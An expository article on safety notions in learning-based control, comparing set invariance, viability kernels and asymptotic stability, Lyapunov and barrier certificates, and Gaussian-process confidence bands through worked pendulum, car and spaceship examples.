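# Set invariance and asymptotic stability as notions of safety in learning-based control

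## What do "safe" and "stable" mean for a controller that learns?

Set invariance and asymptotic stability are two properties from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as cars, robots and aircraft. A set of states is invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. A target point is asymptotically stable if a system that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Engineers use both as formal definitions of safety, but a system can satisfy one without the other. For example, a car that weaves within its lane forever without touching either edge stays in an invariant set but never settles in the middle.

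Engineers use learning-based control when they lack an exact model of the system and must use data to compensate. Proofs of invariance or stability usually rely on a model, so if the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real system.

Mathematicians studied invariance before it was called safety. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo worked out when a set is invariant under a differential equation, in a German paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) put into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The term "safety" comes from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced it for programs in 1977. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies his distinction between safety and liveness to control. Safety means that bad things do not happen, which the paper matches with invariance, and liveness means that good things eventually happen,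 which it matches with asymptotic stability. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), by contrast, safety includes stability, because a learning controller is safe only while the system can still return to its target.

### States, inputs and a model with a hole in it

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car driving towards a wall, distance and speed will do. For an inverted pendulum (a rod that a motor at its foot has to balance upright) the state is the angle from vertical and the rate at which that angle changes. The input u is whatever the controller can set, such as braking force or motor torque. Inputs have limits, and most of the difficulty below comes from those limits. Time advances in steps, and the dynamics f give the next state:

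x⁺ = f(x, u)

A policy π is a rule that assigns an input u = π(x) to every state x. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input.

The designer also fixes a constraint set, the states that the system may occupy; leaving it is a failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a small vehicle on a race track. Its constraint set holds the states in which the vehicle is between the track edges, moves at 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second and turns no faster than a set rate. (A check at the time steps leaves the moments in between uncovered, and they note that sampled systems need care there in practice.)

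In the learning setting the designer knows f only in part. Berkenkamp and colleagues split it into a known and an unknown piece, here called f₀ and g:

f(x, u) = f₀(x, u) + g(x, u)

The prior model f₀ comes from physics. The error g covers everything that model misses, such as friction or a wrongly estimated mass. To measure g at a state x and input u, one has to bring the system to x, apply u and record, with some noise, where it ends up. Some of those experiments end in a crash. Finitely many measurements also leave g undetermined at every unvisited state, so inferring g there requires an assumption. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that a change in state or input changes the outcome by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

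### Why obeying the limits now is not enough

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the wall the car has not touched anything, so its state lies in the constraint set, but even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. Wang and colleagues computed the corresponding safe region for their race track. It shrinks inward from the track edges as speed increases, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn away.

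The pendulum shows the same thing with easier numbers. Reduce it to a single number, the tilt x in degrees, and suppose that the tilt grows by a fifth at every step unless the motor takes some of it back, at most one degree per step:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

This simplified model leaves out the speed that a real pendulum also has. Suppose the designer allows tilts of up to 10 degrees either way. Starting from 8 degrees with the motor at full force, the tilt goes to 8.6, then 9.32, then 10.18. A controller that only checks whether the next state satisfies the constraint will find an acceptable input on the first two steps and none on the third. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) say that a step-by-step constraint fails in general because it can become infeasible, since some states have not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing.

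What one wants instead is a set that the system can stay inside. There are three versions of the idea:

- A set S is *forward invariant* under a policy π if f(x, π(x)) lies in S for every x in S. One step suffices for all time, since the next state is again a state in S.
- A set S is *control invariant* if every x in S has at least one admissible input u for which f(x, u) lies in S. This makes no reference to a particular policy.
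- The *viability kernel* is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set. It contains exactly the states from which some sequence of inputs avoids failure forever.

A largest control invariant set exists because the union of control invariant sets is also control invariant. For the pendulum, it is the interval from −5 to 5 degrees. At 5 degrees, full force just holds the tilt constant (1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5), and beyond that the tilt grows whatever the motor does. So no controller can keep the pendulum within its 10-degree limit from the other half of the constraint set. Starting in the kernel doesn't guarantee safety under a bad policy. With the motor idle, a tilt of 4 degrees grows to 4.8 and then 5.76, which is still well within the limit, but the motor can no longer keep it there.

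One can find the kernel by starting from the whole constraint set, deleting every state from which no input leads back into the set, and repeating with what remains. For the pendulum, the limit shrinks from 10 degrees to 9.17, 8.47 and 7.89, approaching 5 but never reaching it. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes a procedure of this sort and notes that nobody can run it on arbitrary sets. A computer can run it on a grid of states, and the result approaches the true kernel as the grid gets finer.

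*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A spaceship hovers over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. It has four heights and a fifth state, the crash, and at each step it can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. The viability kernel consists of heights 1, 2 and 3. At height 4 the ship is intact, but every available action leads to the crash. At height 3 exactly one action avoids failure, and the ship can hover there forever but never climb back to heights 1 and 2.

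Self-driving car researchers call the states outside the kernel the "inevitable collision set", which *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes as an accepted way to define safety in that field.

### Coming back to a target

Invariance puts no value on where in the set the system is. Asymptotic stability does. It concerns a target x̄ where the closed loop can rest, meaning f(x̄, π(x̄)) = x̄, and in the form that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give, it requires a bound on the distance to the target after k steps:

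‖x_k − x̄‖ ≤ ω(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k)

Here ω is a function that is small when the starting distance is small and shrinks to zero as k grows. The inequality therefore covers both parts of the definition, that a system starting close to the target stays close and that it converges to the target over time. The inequality only has to hold for starting points within some positive distance of the target, and that distance may be tiny.

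In practice, it matters how far from the target stability holds. The region of attraction is the set of states from which a given policy brings the system to the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues motivate it with a self-driving car that experiments to improve. After each experiment, the car should be able to return to, say, a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. Their definition also requires forward invariance, which means that a trajectory that starts in the region stays in it on the way to the target.

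The policy u = −0.7x, capped at the motor's limit of one degree, steers the pendulum toward the target 0. Near the target, the tilt halves at every step (1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x). Further out, the motor runs at full force and still reduces the tilt as long as it is below 5 degrees. At exactly 5 degrees the tilt stays constant, so that state is viable but not attracted to the target. If the policy uses at most half of the motor's force, the region of attraction shrinks to tilts below 2.5 degrees, while the viability kernel still ends at 5. This is because the region of attraction is defined for a particular policy, whereas the kernel depends only on the dynamics, the input limits and the constraint set.

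### Two tests that look one step ahead

Checking these definitions directly would require following every trajectory forever. Control theorists instead find a function on the state space and check an inequality at each state, one step ahead.

For stability the tool is a Lyapunov function V, a continuous function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Put the target at 0. The test, as Berkenkamp and colleagues state it for Lipschitz continuous dynamics, is that for some level c > 0

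V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 with V(x) ≤ c

If this decrease condition holds, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction. The state cannot leave the set, because V would have to rise. V also cannot level off at a positive value, because on a closed and bounded set that excludes a neighborhood of the target, continuity guarantees a minimum positive drop per step. V therefore falls below any given positive value in finitely many steps. For the pendulum, V(x) = x² works for every c below 25. For mechanical systems in general, the energy is often a good candidate, though finding a suitable V can be hard.

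For invariance the tool is a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly on the set S that one wants to keep. The input must satisfy

h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x in S

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. The proof takes one line. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(f(x, u)) ≥ h(x) − α(h(x)) ≥ 0, so the next state is in S as well. Wang and colleagues write the same condition as a floor under the next value of h. The choice α(r) = r gives back the bare definition of invariance, and a smaller α makes the system slow down earlier as it nears the edge. The test constrains the input directly, which is why it turns up inside safety filters, components that change a proposed input only when it would be unsafe.

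On the pendulum, take h(x) = 5 − |x| and α(r) = 0.2r, so that each step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin. At 2 degrees the margin is 3, so the next margin must be at least 2.4. With the motor idle, the tilt grows to 2.4 degrees and the margin falls to 2.6, so the barrier test allows the pendulum to drift outward. At 4 degrees the margin is 1 and the next must be at least 0.8, so the motor has to cancel at least 0.6 degrees of the tilt's growth. At 5 degrees it has to run at full force. The Lyapunov test is stricter. At 2 degrees it already requires the motor to cancel more than 0.4 degrees, because the tilt has to shrink at every step. As Ames and colleagues observe, a Lyapunov function also makes each of its smaller level sets invariant, whereas a barrier function has to keep only one set invariant.

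Both tests contain f(x, u), and the learning controller doesn't have f. It has f₀ and some data.

### Estimating the missing part, with error bars

A popular way to estimate g is Gaussian process regression, which returns two numbers at every point: a prediction (the mean μ) and an uncertainty (the standard deviation σ). The user supplies a kernel κ, a function that states how strongly the values of g at two points should go together. Typically the answer is "strongly" for points close to each other and "hardly at all" for distant ones. Write z for a pair of state and input, y for the measured values of g at the visited points, K for the table of kernel values between the visited points, k for the list of kernel values between those points and z, and s² for the noise variance. Then, in the version with one output that Schoellig and colleagues set out,

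μ(z) = kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k

The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The uncertainty at z is its value before any data, κ(z, z), minus an amount that depends on how strongly the function's value at z is correlated with its values at the visited points.

The second formula does not contain y, so for a given kernel, σ depends on where the measurements are taken but not on their values. Suppose there is one measurement, κ(z, z) = 1 and s² = 0.01. If the kernel gives a correlation of 0.8 between the measured point and z, then σ is about 0.61. If the user had chosen a smoother kernel, with a correlation of 0.99, the same measurement would give a σ of about 0.17, a reduction by a factor of 3.5 with no new information about the system.

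Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving over unknown terrain. The true height profile is a cosine, and one stretch of road has no measurements. A Gaussian process with kernel settings tuned to the data gives a wide uncertainty band over that stretch, as it should. A model built on the right periodic functions predicts well even there. With the wrong functions or kernel settings, the predictions can be biased while their uncertainty bands are too narrow.

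To turn μ and σ into something that a proof can use, one multiplies σ by a number β and takes the range μ ± βσ as the confidence band. Berkenkamp and colleagues state what the band has to satisfy as an assumption, that of a "well-calibrated model". With μ and σ now for the full dynamics f, and after any number n of measurements,

‖f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)‖ ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u) for all x, all u and all n, with probability at least 1 − δ

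A certificate needs the band to hold for all states in the set at once, because the system may visit any of them. An ordinary 95% error bar covers the truth at one given point in 95% of data sets, but with many such bars, at least one can easily miss in nearly every data set. How large β must be for the whole band to hold depends on facts about g that the data do not supply.

The band makes the one-step tests usable again. The certified set consists of the states that pass these tests for every value of f that the band allows.

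### Which property, and how surely

Two claims that a learned controller is "provably safe" can therefore differ in two unrelated ways. First, the property may be either invariance, which is permissive, or asymptotic stability, which is strict. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) remark in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that safety usually means invariance, and that in practice people often want the stronger guarantee of stability. Second, the guarantees may differ in certainty. A deterministic guarantee holds for every system and noise sequence that the stated assumptions allow, while a guarantee built on a confidence band holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

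| Property promised | Deterministically | With probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance (permissive) | No allowed system or noise sequence takes the state out of the certified set. | The state never leaves the certified set, except in an event of probability at most δ. |
| Asymptotic stability (strict) | For every allowed system, the state stays near the target and converges to it. | The state stays near the target and converges to it, except in an event of probability at most δ. |

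Berkenkamp and colleagues belong in the bottom right cell: a strict property, promised with high probability. The robust methods that Wang and colleagues mention, which treat uncertainty as a disturbance within known bounds and cover every disturbance in that range, belong in the top left. (If a disturbance keeps pushing the system, exact convergence is usually too much to hope for. The robust notion of stability that Schoellig and colleagues describe settles for a neighbourhood of the target, with a size that depends on the disturbance.)

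The δ in the bottom right cell applies once, to whether the band contains f everywhere, and is not a failure rate per step or per trip. If the band does contain f everywhere, every certificate derived from it holds for all time; otherwise, the proof guarantees nothing about what happens next. Chance can also enter through fresh random disturbances at every step, and Schoellig and colleagues define separate notions of invariance and stability for that case, in probability or in expectation. Berkenkamp and colleagues study a system without such disturbances. Its dynamics are deterministic, and the measurement noise is in the data.

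The pendulum can illustrate all four cells. Suppose we know only that the growth factor lies between 1.15 and 1.25. In the worst case, 1.25, full force can just hold a tilt of 4 degrees, so the certified set runs from −4 to 4. A policy that keeps the tilt within 4 degrees provides invariance, and one that also drives every smaller tilt to zero provides stability. If the interval follows from a hard physical limit on the rod and the motor, both guarantees are deterministic. If it is a 95% confidence interval from data, both hold with probability at least 0.95, although the certified set, the policy and the arithmetic are the same. If the true factor is 1.3, the real kernel ends at 3.33 degrees, and a pendulum released at 3.9 degrees, inside the certified set, passes the 10-degree limit on the tenth step even with the motor at full force throughout.

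## Is asymptotic stability a stricter demand than invariance?

Asymptotic stability is stricter than invariance when both are required of the same set, because every asymptotically stable set is forward invariant but many invariant sets do not attract nearby states. Usually, the designer wants a point to be stable and a set of states around it to be invariant. Neither property then implies the other, and the system may violate its limits before converging to the target.

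Comparing the two on the same set requires a notion of stability for sets. Let d(x, S) be the distance from a state x to the nearest point of S, so that it is zero for states in S. A closed set S is asymptotically stable if, for all starting states in some region around S,

d(x_k, S) ≤ ω(d(x₀, S), k)

Here ω is the same kind of function as in the definition for a point, and it is zero when the starting distance is zero. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) derives invariance directly from this inequality. A state that starts in S has distance zero from S, so the right-hand side is zero for every k and the state never leaves S.

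The reverse already fails for a rotation. Suppose that each step turns the state by 10 degrees around the origin of a plane. Every disc around the origin is forward invariant, but every trajectory keeps its distance from the origin forever. Sometimes that kind of motion is the whole purpose of the machine. A robot that patrols a building should stay in the corridors and never come to rest, so a stable resting point would be a fault in it. (One can still ask for the patrol route as a whole to be asymptotically stable, so that the robot returns to the route after a push.)

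Closed orbits also explain why the two certificates look so different. A Lyapunov function must decrease along trajectories everywhere outside the target, which is impossible on a closed orbit there because the function returns to its old value after one lap. A converse theorem for safety shows that if a system is safe, a function exists that proves it. In *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, Mestres and Cortés (2024) point out that an earlier theorem of this kind assumed a function that strictly increases along every solution, which excludes systems with limit cycles. The barrier condition only limits how fast h may fall, so h can rise and fall around the orbit as long as it stays non-negative.

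### Converging by way of forbidden states

Here is a system with two coordinates and no input:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + x₂

x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂

Each coordinate loses a tenth of its value per step, and the second coordinate's old value is also added to the first. The origin is asymptotically stable, and every starting state converges to it. From x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the first coordinate goes to 1, 1.8 and 2.43, peaks near 3.87 at the ninth and tenth steps, and then declines towards zero. If the constraint set requires x₁ to stay between −2 and 2, the system violates it at the third step. The definition of stability allows the state to move away from the origin at first, as long as it stays close whenever it starts close enough.

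A Lyapunov function can rule out the detour, provided that one looks at the right level set. For this system

V(x) = x₁² + 30x₂²

works. The heavy weight on x₂ reflects how much of it ends up in x₁ later. The change in V over one step is −0.19x₁² + 1.8x₁x₂ − 4.7x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The states with V(x) ≤ 4 form a flat ellipse that just fits between x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2. As with any such level set, a state in the ellipse stays there and converges, so both properties follow from the one inequality. The starting state above has V = 30, far outside the ellipse.

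The ellipse is a cautious answer. With x₁ = 0 it contains starting values of x₂ up to about 0.37, while the true limit for staying inside the constraint is about 0.52. One might suspect that some safe and convergent starting states have no Lyapunov function at all. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, prove that this does not happen, at least in continuous time. Their theorem concerns a closed unsafe set, a bounded target set that does not touch it, and disturbances up to a fixed size. It equates two statements:

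- The target set is asymptotically stable, and from every state in a given starting set, all solutions converge to it and avoid the unsafe set.
- A smooth function V exists on an open domain that contains the target set and the starting set but no unsafe state. V is zero exactly on the target set, falls along every solution outside it, and grows without bound towards the edge of the domain.

The last condition keeps the state inside the domain, because V would have to rise to infinity for a solution to reach the edge, but V decreases along solutions. The domain can be as large as the set of all states from which every solution converges and avoids the unsafe set. So whenever a system has both properties, there is a function V with a level set inside the allowed states, but the theorem does not show how to find it.

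### What each notion permits the controller to do

To see what the stricter demand costs, take the pendulum again with a motor half as strong and a limit of 3 degrees:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 3

Full force is just enough to hold the rod at 2.5 degrees, where 1.2x − 0.5 = x, so the viability kernel runs from −2.5 to 2.5. From every tilt strictly inside the kernel, the motor can reduce the tilt, with full force far from the target of 0 and less force close to it, so some policy returns the rod to the target. The two endpoints are the only states from which a controller can keep the rod in the kernel but cannot return it to 0.

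The notions differ far more in the actions they allow. The table compares the inputs that pass three tests: invariance of the kernel; a barrier condition with b(x) = 2.5 − |x| and b(x⁺) ≥ 0.5b(x), so each step uses at most half of the remaining margin; and the Lyapunov decrease condition with V(x) = x².

| Tilt x | Invariance | Barrier condition | Lyapunov condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any input | any input | u < −0.2 |
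| 1.5 | any input | u ≤ 0.2 | u < −0.3 |
| 2 | u ≤ 0.1 | u ≤ −0.15 | u < −0.4 |
| 2.5 | only u = −0.5 | only u = −0.5 | none |

At a tilt of 2 degrees, invariance allows 60% of the motor's range, the barrier condition 35% and the Lyapunov condition 10%. The gap between invariance and the Lyapunov condition widens closer to the target. Up to about 1.67 degrees, invariance allows the full range, because even full force away from the target leaves the rod inside the kernel. The Lyapunov condition never allows more than about 45% of the range, or any push away from the target. Very close to the target, it also rules out pushing back too hard. At 0.1 degrees, full force toward the target would make the rod overshoot to −0.38 degrees.

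The barrier condition is between the other two in the table, but it belongs with invariance because it never requires the tilt to shrink. A policy that applies no force at 1 degree and a force of −0.44 at 1.2 degrees passes the barrier test at every step, even though the rod rocks between those two tilts forever.

A learning controller can experiment only with the inputs that its safety condition permits. Invariance lets it try the motor in both directions over most of the kernel and record the results, but the Lyapunov condition prevents it from ever observing the effect of a positive force at a positive tilt.

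That comparison is a little unfair to stability, because the last column depends on the choice of V(x) = x², and another Lyapunov function would give a different column. No single input at 1 degree rules out convergence, since the rod stays inside the kernel and a good policy can still bring it back. Convergence depends only on the infinite tail of a trajectory, so finitely many such steps do not prevent it. The Lyapunov condition makes convergence checkable at each step, but it also forbids many harmless inputs.

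The two notions do not always agree so closely on which states are safe. The rod can return to zero from nearly every viable tilt because the motor can push it both ways. The spaceship described earlier can hover at height 3 forever but cannot climb back from there. If its target were height 1, height 3 would be viable but outside every policy's region of attraction.

### When a disturbance keeps pushing

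Suppose that a draught adds up to a tenth of a degree per step, in either direction:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

Against the worst draught, full force holds the rod steady only at 2 degrees, where 1.2x − 0.5 + 0.1 = x. The interval from −2 to 2 is still invariant in the full sense, because a controller can keep the tilt inside it forever, whatever the draught does. Outside it there is no such guarantee. If the draught always pushes outwards, a rod released at 2.2 degrees passes the 3-degree limit at the ninth step, even with the motor at full force. The disturbance therefore shrinks the certified interval by a fifth.

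Stability suffers differently. No controller can hold the rod at exactly 0, because the draught acts after the motor has chosen its force. The property itself has to give way to a weaker one, input-to-state stability, which Schoellig and colleagues define by

‖x_k − x̄‖ ≤ ω(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest ‖w_j‖ up to step k)

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The first term is the old definition, and it fades with time. The second stays for as long as the disturbance does, and without any disturbance the inequality turns back into asymptotic stability.

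With the policy u = −0.7x, which stays within the motor's limit for tilts up to about 0.7 degrees, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + w. Adding up the draughts gives

|x_k| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 0.2

so the rod ends up within 0.2 degrees of the target, and γ(s) = 2s. A more aggressive policy, u = −1.2x, cancels the whole tilt at each step and leaves only the latest draught, 0.1 degrees at most. No policy can guarantee less.

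Under the matching Lyapunov test, V may rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance. With V(x) = |x|, the gentler policy gives V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −0.5|x| + |w|. The right-hand side is guaranteed to be negative only while the tilt is above 0.2 degrees, so convergence is guaranteed only down to that tilt.

If the draught is random, with mean zero and a known variance, we can use a weaker condition. Schoellig and colleagues require V to fall on average, up to a constant c. For V(x) = x² and the same policy, the expected change is −0.75x² plus the variance of w. If the draught is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the root-mean-square tilt settles at about 0.07 degrees, a third of the worst-case figure, though the rod can tilt further at any particular moment.

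In learning-based control, w can include model error as well as disturbances like a draught. Schoellig and colleagues define it this way, so a learned model whose error never exceeds 0.1 leads to the same arithmetic. Convergence depends on whether the error goes to zero at the target. The tilt can still converge exactly if the error shrinks with it, as when the growth factor is slightly wrong, but not if the error is a constant offset.

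### Safe sets that pull the state back

Invariance constrains only trajectories that start inside the safe set. If a gust or a modelling error pushes the state out, the invariance certificate no longer applies, and the controller may not be designed to respond. Requiring the safe set itself to be asymptotically stable covers this case. This requirement lies between invariance alone and convergence to a point, because the controller can act freely inside the set as long as it keeps the state there, but must bring the state back if it leaves.

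Xu and colleagues show that a barrier function is enough to prove asymptotic stability of the set if its inequality also holds on an open region around the set. Outside the set, h and α(h) are both negative, so the barrier inequality forces h to increase. The function that is zero on the set and equal to −h outside it is then a Lyapunov function for the set.

The pendulum shows when recovery is possible. Suppose the designer wants tilts of at most 2 degrees, there is no draught, and something knocks the rod to 2.3 degrees. With h(x) = 2 − |x| and α(r) = 0.1r, the margin is −0.3 and must be at least −0.27 after the next step. Full force brings it to −0.26, which meets the condition. At full force, the rod takes nine steps to return to the set from 2.4 degrees and never returns from 2.5. If the designer had chosen the whole viability kernel as the safe set, recovery would be impossible, because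 failure is by definition unavoidable from any state outside the kernel. A safe set therefore allows recovery only if it leaves room inside the kernel, and the input limits determine how much room is available.

Without input limits, much stronger statements are possible. Nanayakkara and colleagues add a margin to the barrier inequality that depends on y, a measure of how strongly the input affects h. One of their choices is c₁y + c₂y², with positive constants c₁ and c₂. If the input that reaches the system differs from the intended one by at most c₁, the original set stays asymptotically stable. For a larger error d, a slightly inflated set takes its place. With α(r) = r, it consists of the states with

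h(x) ≥ −(d − c₁)²/(4c₂)

For c₁ = 0.1, c₂ = 1 and d = 0.3, the boundary moves from h = 0 to h = −0.01. The designer needs to know d to calculate how far the set has grown, but not to build the controller. The linear term protects the original set against small errors, and the quadratic term makes safety degrade gradually under large ones. Earlier methods used only one of these terms.

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add recovery to a safety filter for learning controllers. They start with a filter that, at each step, searches for a sequence of N inputs that keeps the predicted states within the constraints and ends in a small terminal set known to be invariant. Among these plans, it picks the one whose first input is closest to the learning controller's proposed input. The states for which a plan exists form an invariant set. After an unexpected disturbance,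 however, there may be no plan, and the filter then returns no input.

The obvious repair is to soften the constraints by allowing violations in the plan and minimising their total. This ensures that there is always a plan, but not that the system will return to within its limits. Suppose the current plan breaks a limit by 1 metre three steps from now. One step later, the rest of the same plan still breaks it by 1 metre, now two steps ahead. The total has not gone down, and the method doesn't force it to.

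Wabersich and Zeilinger change two things. They tighten the limits more and more along the plan, say by 0.1 metres per step. The violation in the example then counts as 1.3 metres when it is three steps away and 1.2 metres when it is two steps away, so carrying on with the old plan already reduces the total. They also place a barrier function on the last planned state, one that can be made to decrease outside the terminal set, which deals with plans too short to reach that set. The total to be minimised is

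h_PB(x) = a·ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖

where ξ_i is the violation of the tightened limit at planned step i, ξ_N is how far the terminal barrier function exceeds its allowed value, and a is a weight. The function h_PB is zero exactly where a plan without violations exists. Their main theorem says that for a large enough weight a, h_PB is itself a barrier function, valid on a region around that zero set. The set is therefore asymptotically stable, and the filter steers the system back after a violation. They tested the method in simulation, on a linear system with two states and on a nonlinear vehicle model.

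The guarantee covers recovery from a region whose size depends on the terminal barrier function and on *a*, and it assumes the model is correct once the disturbance has passed. The tightening also makes the recovery target smaller than the set of states the original filter could handle.

Most earlier work on softened predictive control instead requires the system to return all the way to a fixed point. Wabersich and Zeilinger object that such a controller may violate the constraints for longer in order to approach that point. A learning controller with an open-ended task may also have no sensible fixed point.

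### Asking for both at once

In many applications, the designer wants the system to converge to a target while staying within limits. The designer usually constructs a Lyapunov function V for the target and a barrier function h for the limits separately, then looks at each step for an input that satisfies the inequalities for both. Mestres and Cortés call V and h compatible if such an input exists at every state of the safe set, and strictly compatible if an input can satisfy both inequalities strictly at every state of the set except the target.

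On the pendulum, stability and invariance do not conflict inside the kernel, because any input that shrinks the tilt also increases the margin. Xu and colleagues give a driving example in which a conflict is unavoidable. A car with adaptive cruise control should converge to a set speed and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Suppose the set speed is 30 metres per second, the truck ahead is doing 20, and the required gap is the distance the car travels in two seconds. Once the gap is down to 40 metres and the car is also doing 20, the Lyapunov condition requires the car to speed up and the barrier condition forbids it, so no input satisfies both.

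*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025) describes relaxing the Lyapunov condition as the common choice when compatibility fails. The controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step, in which the barrier condition is hard and the Lyapunov condition has a penalised slack variable δ. The car then follows the truck at 20 metres per second and accelerates when the truck leaves the lane. Putting the barrier condition first is plainly right for the car.

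Still, the slack can cost more than one would expect. On the pendulum, let the controller choose u and δ to minimise u² + pδ² under two conditions: the next tilt is at most 0.9|x| + δ, and b(x⁺) ≥ 0.5b(x) as before. At 1 degree the input u = −0.3 satisfies both with no slack at all. The optimiser nevertheless uses some, because a little slack saves motor force. Working out the minimum for moderate tilts gives u = −0.3x·p/(1 + p), and the outcome depends on the price p:

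- With p = 10, each step multiplies the tilt by about 0.93, and the rod converges.
- With p = 2, the tilt stays exactly where it is.
- With p = 1, each step multiplies the tilt by 1.05. The rod drifts outwards until the barrier condition takes over, and approaches 2.5 degrees, where the motor has to hold it at full force.

In the last case the controller never breaks a limit, but it also never returns to a target that it could easily have reached. This happens because the quadratic penalty barely penalises small amounts of slack. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems a sufficiently large linear penalty makes the relaxation exact, so the optimiser violates the softened condition only when it must. On the pendulum, replacing pδ² by δ is enough to fix the problem.

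In *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) study these unwanted resting points in general, for controllers of this type in continuous time. They find two kinds. Some lie in the interior of the safe set, where the system's own motion balances the weakened push towards the target. Others lie on the boundary, where the barrier condition cancels what is left of that push. A system that comes to rest at either kind of point is deadlocked, meaning that it is safe but will never finish its task.

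Obstacles produce deadlocks even if the penalty is well chosen. If a wide, flat wall stands between a target and a robot that can move in any direction on a floor, the robot drives straight at the target until the barrier condition stops it at the wall. Moving left or right would bring it no closer at first, so it stays. If someone pushes it a little to one side, heading for the target brings it back to the same spot. Behind a round pillar, the robot gets stuck only on the exact line through the target and the pillar's centre, and any sideways nudge frees it. Reis and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a resting point is always stable if as many boundaries meet there as the state has dimensions. On a floor, a robot that comes to rest in the corner between two walls therefore stays stuck there.

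A better choice of V can move such a point but cannot remove the problem. Building on an earlier result, Mestres and Cortés prove that no strictly compatible pair exists if the unsafe states include a bounded piece, such as a free-standing pillar in a room. In that case, no policy that varies smoothly enough with the state (locally Lipschitz) can bring the robot to the target from every safe state while avoiding the pillar. The robot has to pass on the left from some states and on the right from others, and where these two groups of states meet, a policy without abrupt switches cannot take it around either side. Liu and colleagues avoid the contradiction by restricting the domain of their Lyapunov function to states from which the system reaches the target safely, which excludes the line behind the pillar.

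Reinforcement learning often relaxes the limits, replacing them with a bound on the expected total cost of violations, as Schoellig and colleagues describe. This is a weaker demand than invariance, because a policy can meet the bound and still occasionally leave the constraint set. It suits settings where occasional failures are acceptable.

### One function in place of two

A control Lyapunov-barrier function is an attempt to merge two inequalities that can conflict. It is a single function that is positive at all unsafe states and that some input can decrease at every safe state other than the target. For the pendulum with a limit of 2 degrees, one example is x² − 4, which is positive beyond the limit and negative within it. The motor can decrease it everywhere within the limit except at 0.

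*A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* contains a short proof that a strictly compatible pair exists if and only if a single continuously differentiable Lyapunov function certifies both safety and stability. So if no such function exists, every pair will conflict somewhere or, at best, be compatible but not strictly so. In principle, a designer therefore loses nothing by working with two functions instead of merging them into one. *Construction of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions from CLF-CBF Pairs* (2026) counts the flexibility of separate design as an advantage of the pair and the possible conflict as a disadvantage.

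The existence results also depend on what is required of the pair. Mestres and Cortés show that if a single sufficiently regular controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant and brings every state in it to the target, then a compatible pair exists for that set. They also show by a counterexample that having some V and some h, each valid on its own, does not guarantee a strictly compatible pair. Finally, they point out that if a certificate grows without bound at the edge of the safe set, as the one in the theorem of Liu and colleagues does at the edge of its domain, a controller computed from it is not well defined on the edge itself, where it is needed most.

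Recent work has moved from proving that control Lyapunov-barrier functions exist to constructing them. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) gives computer-verifiable conditions that ensure strict compatibility when the inputs have limits. A formula then patches V and h together into one smooth function that is correct by construction. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) has the same goal and also uses smooth patching. The 2026 paper on constructing such functions from pairs includes nonlinear examples in which a controller based on V alone breaks the limits and one based on the merged function does not.

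*Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) defines such a function on the largest possible domain, the set of all states from which some controller can reach the target without breaking the limits. For the pendulum, this domain is the viability kernel without its two endpoints. Calculating it requires the growth factor of 1.2 and the force of the motor, which a learning controller has to estimate from data.

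## How is a region of attraction certified from a learned model?

One certifies a region of attraction from a learned model by finding a level set of the Lyapunov function in which every state passes the Lyapunov test, even for the worst next state the confidence band allows. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues built this test into a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves its policy by trial and error. Most of the newer methods described below replace one part of their algorithm.

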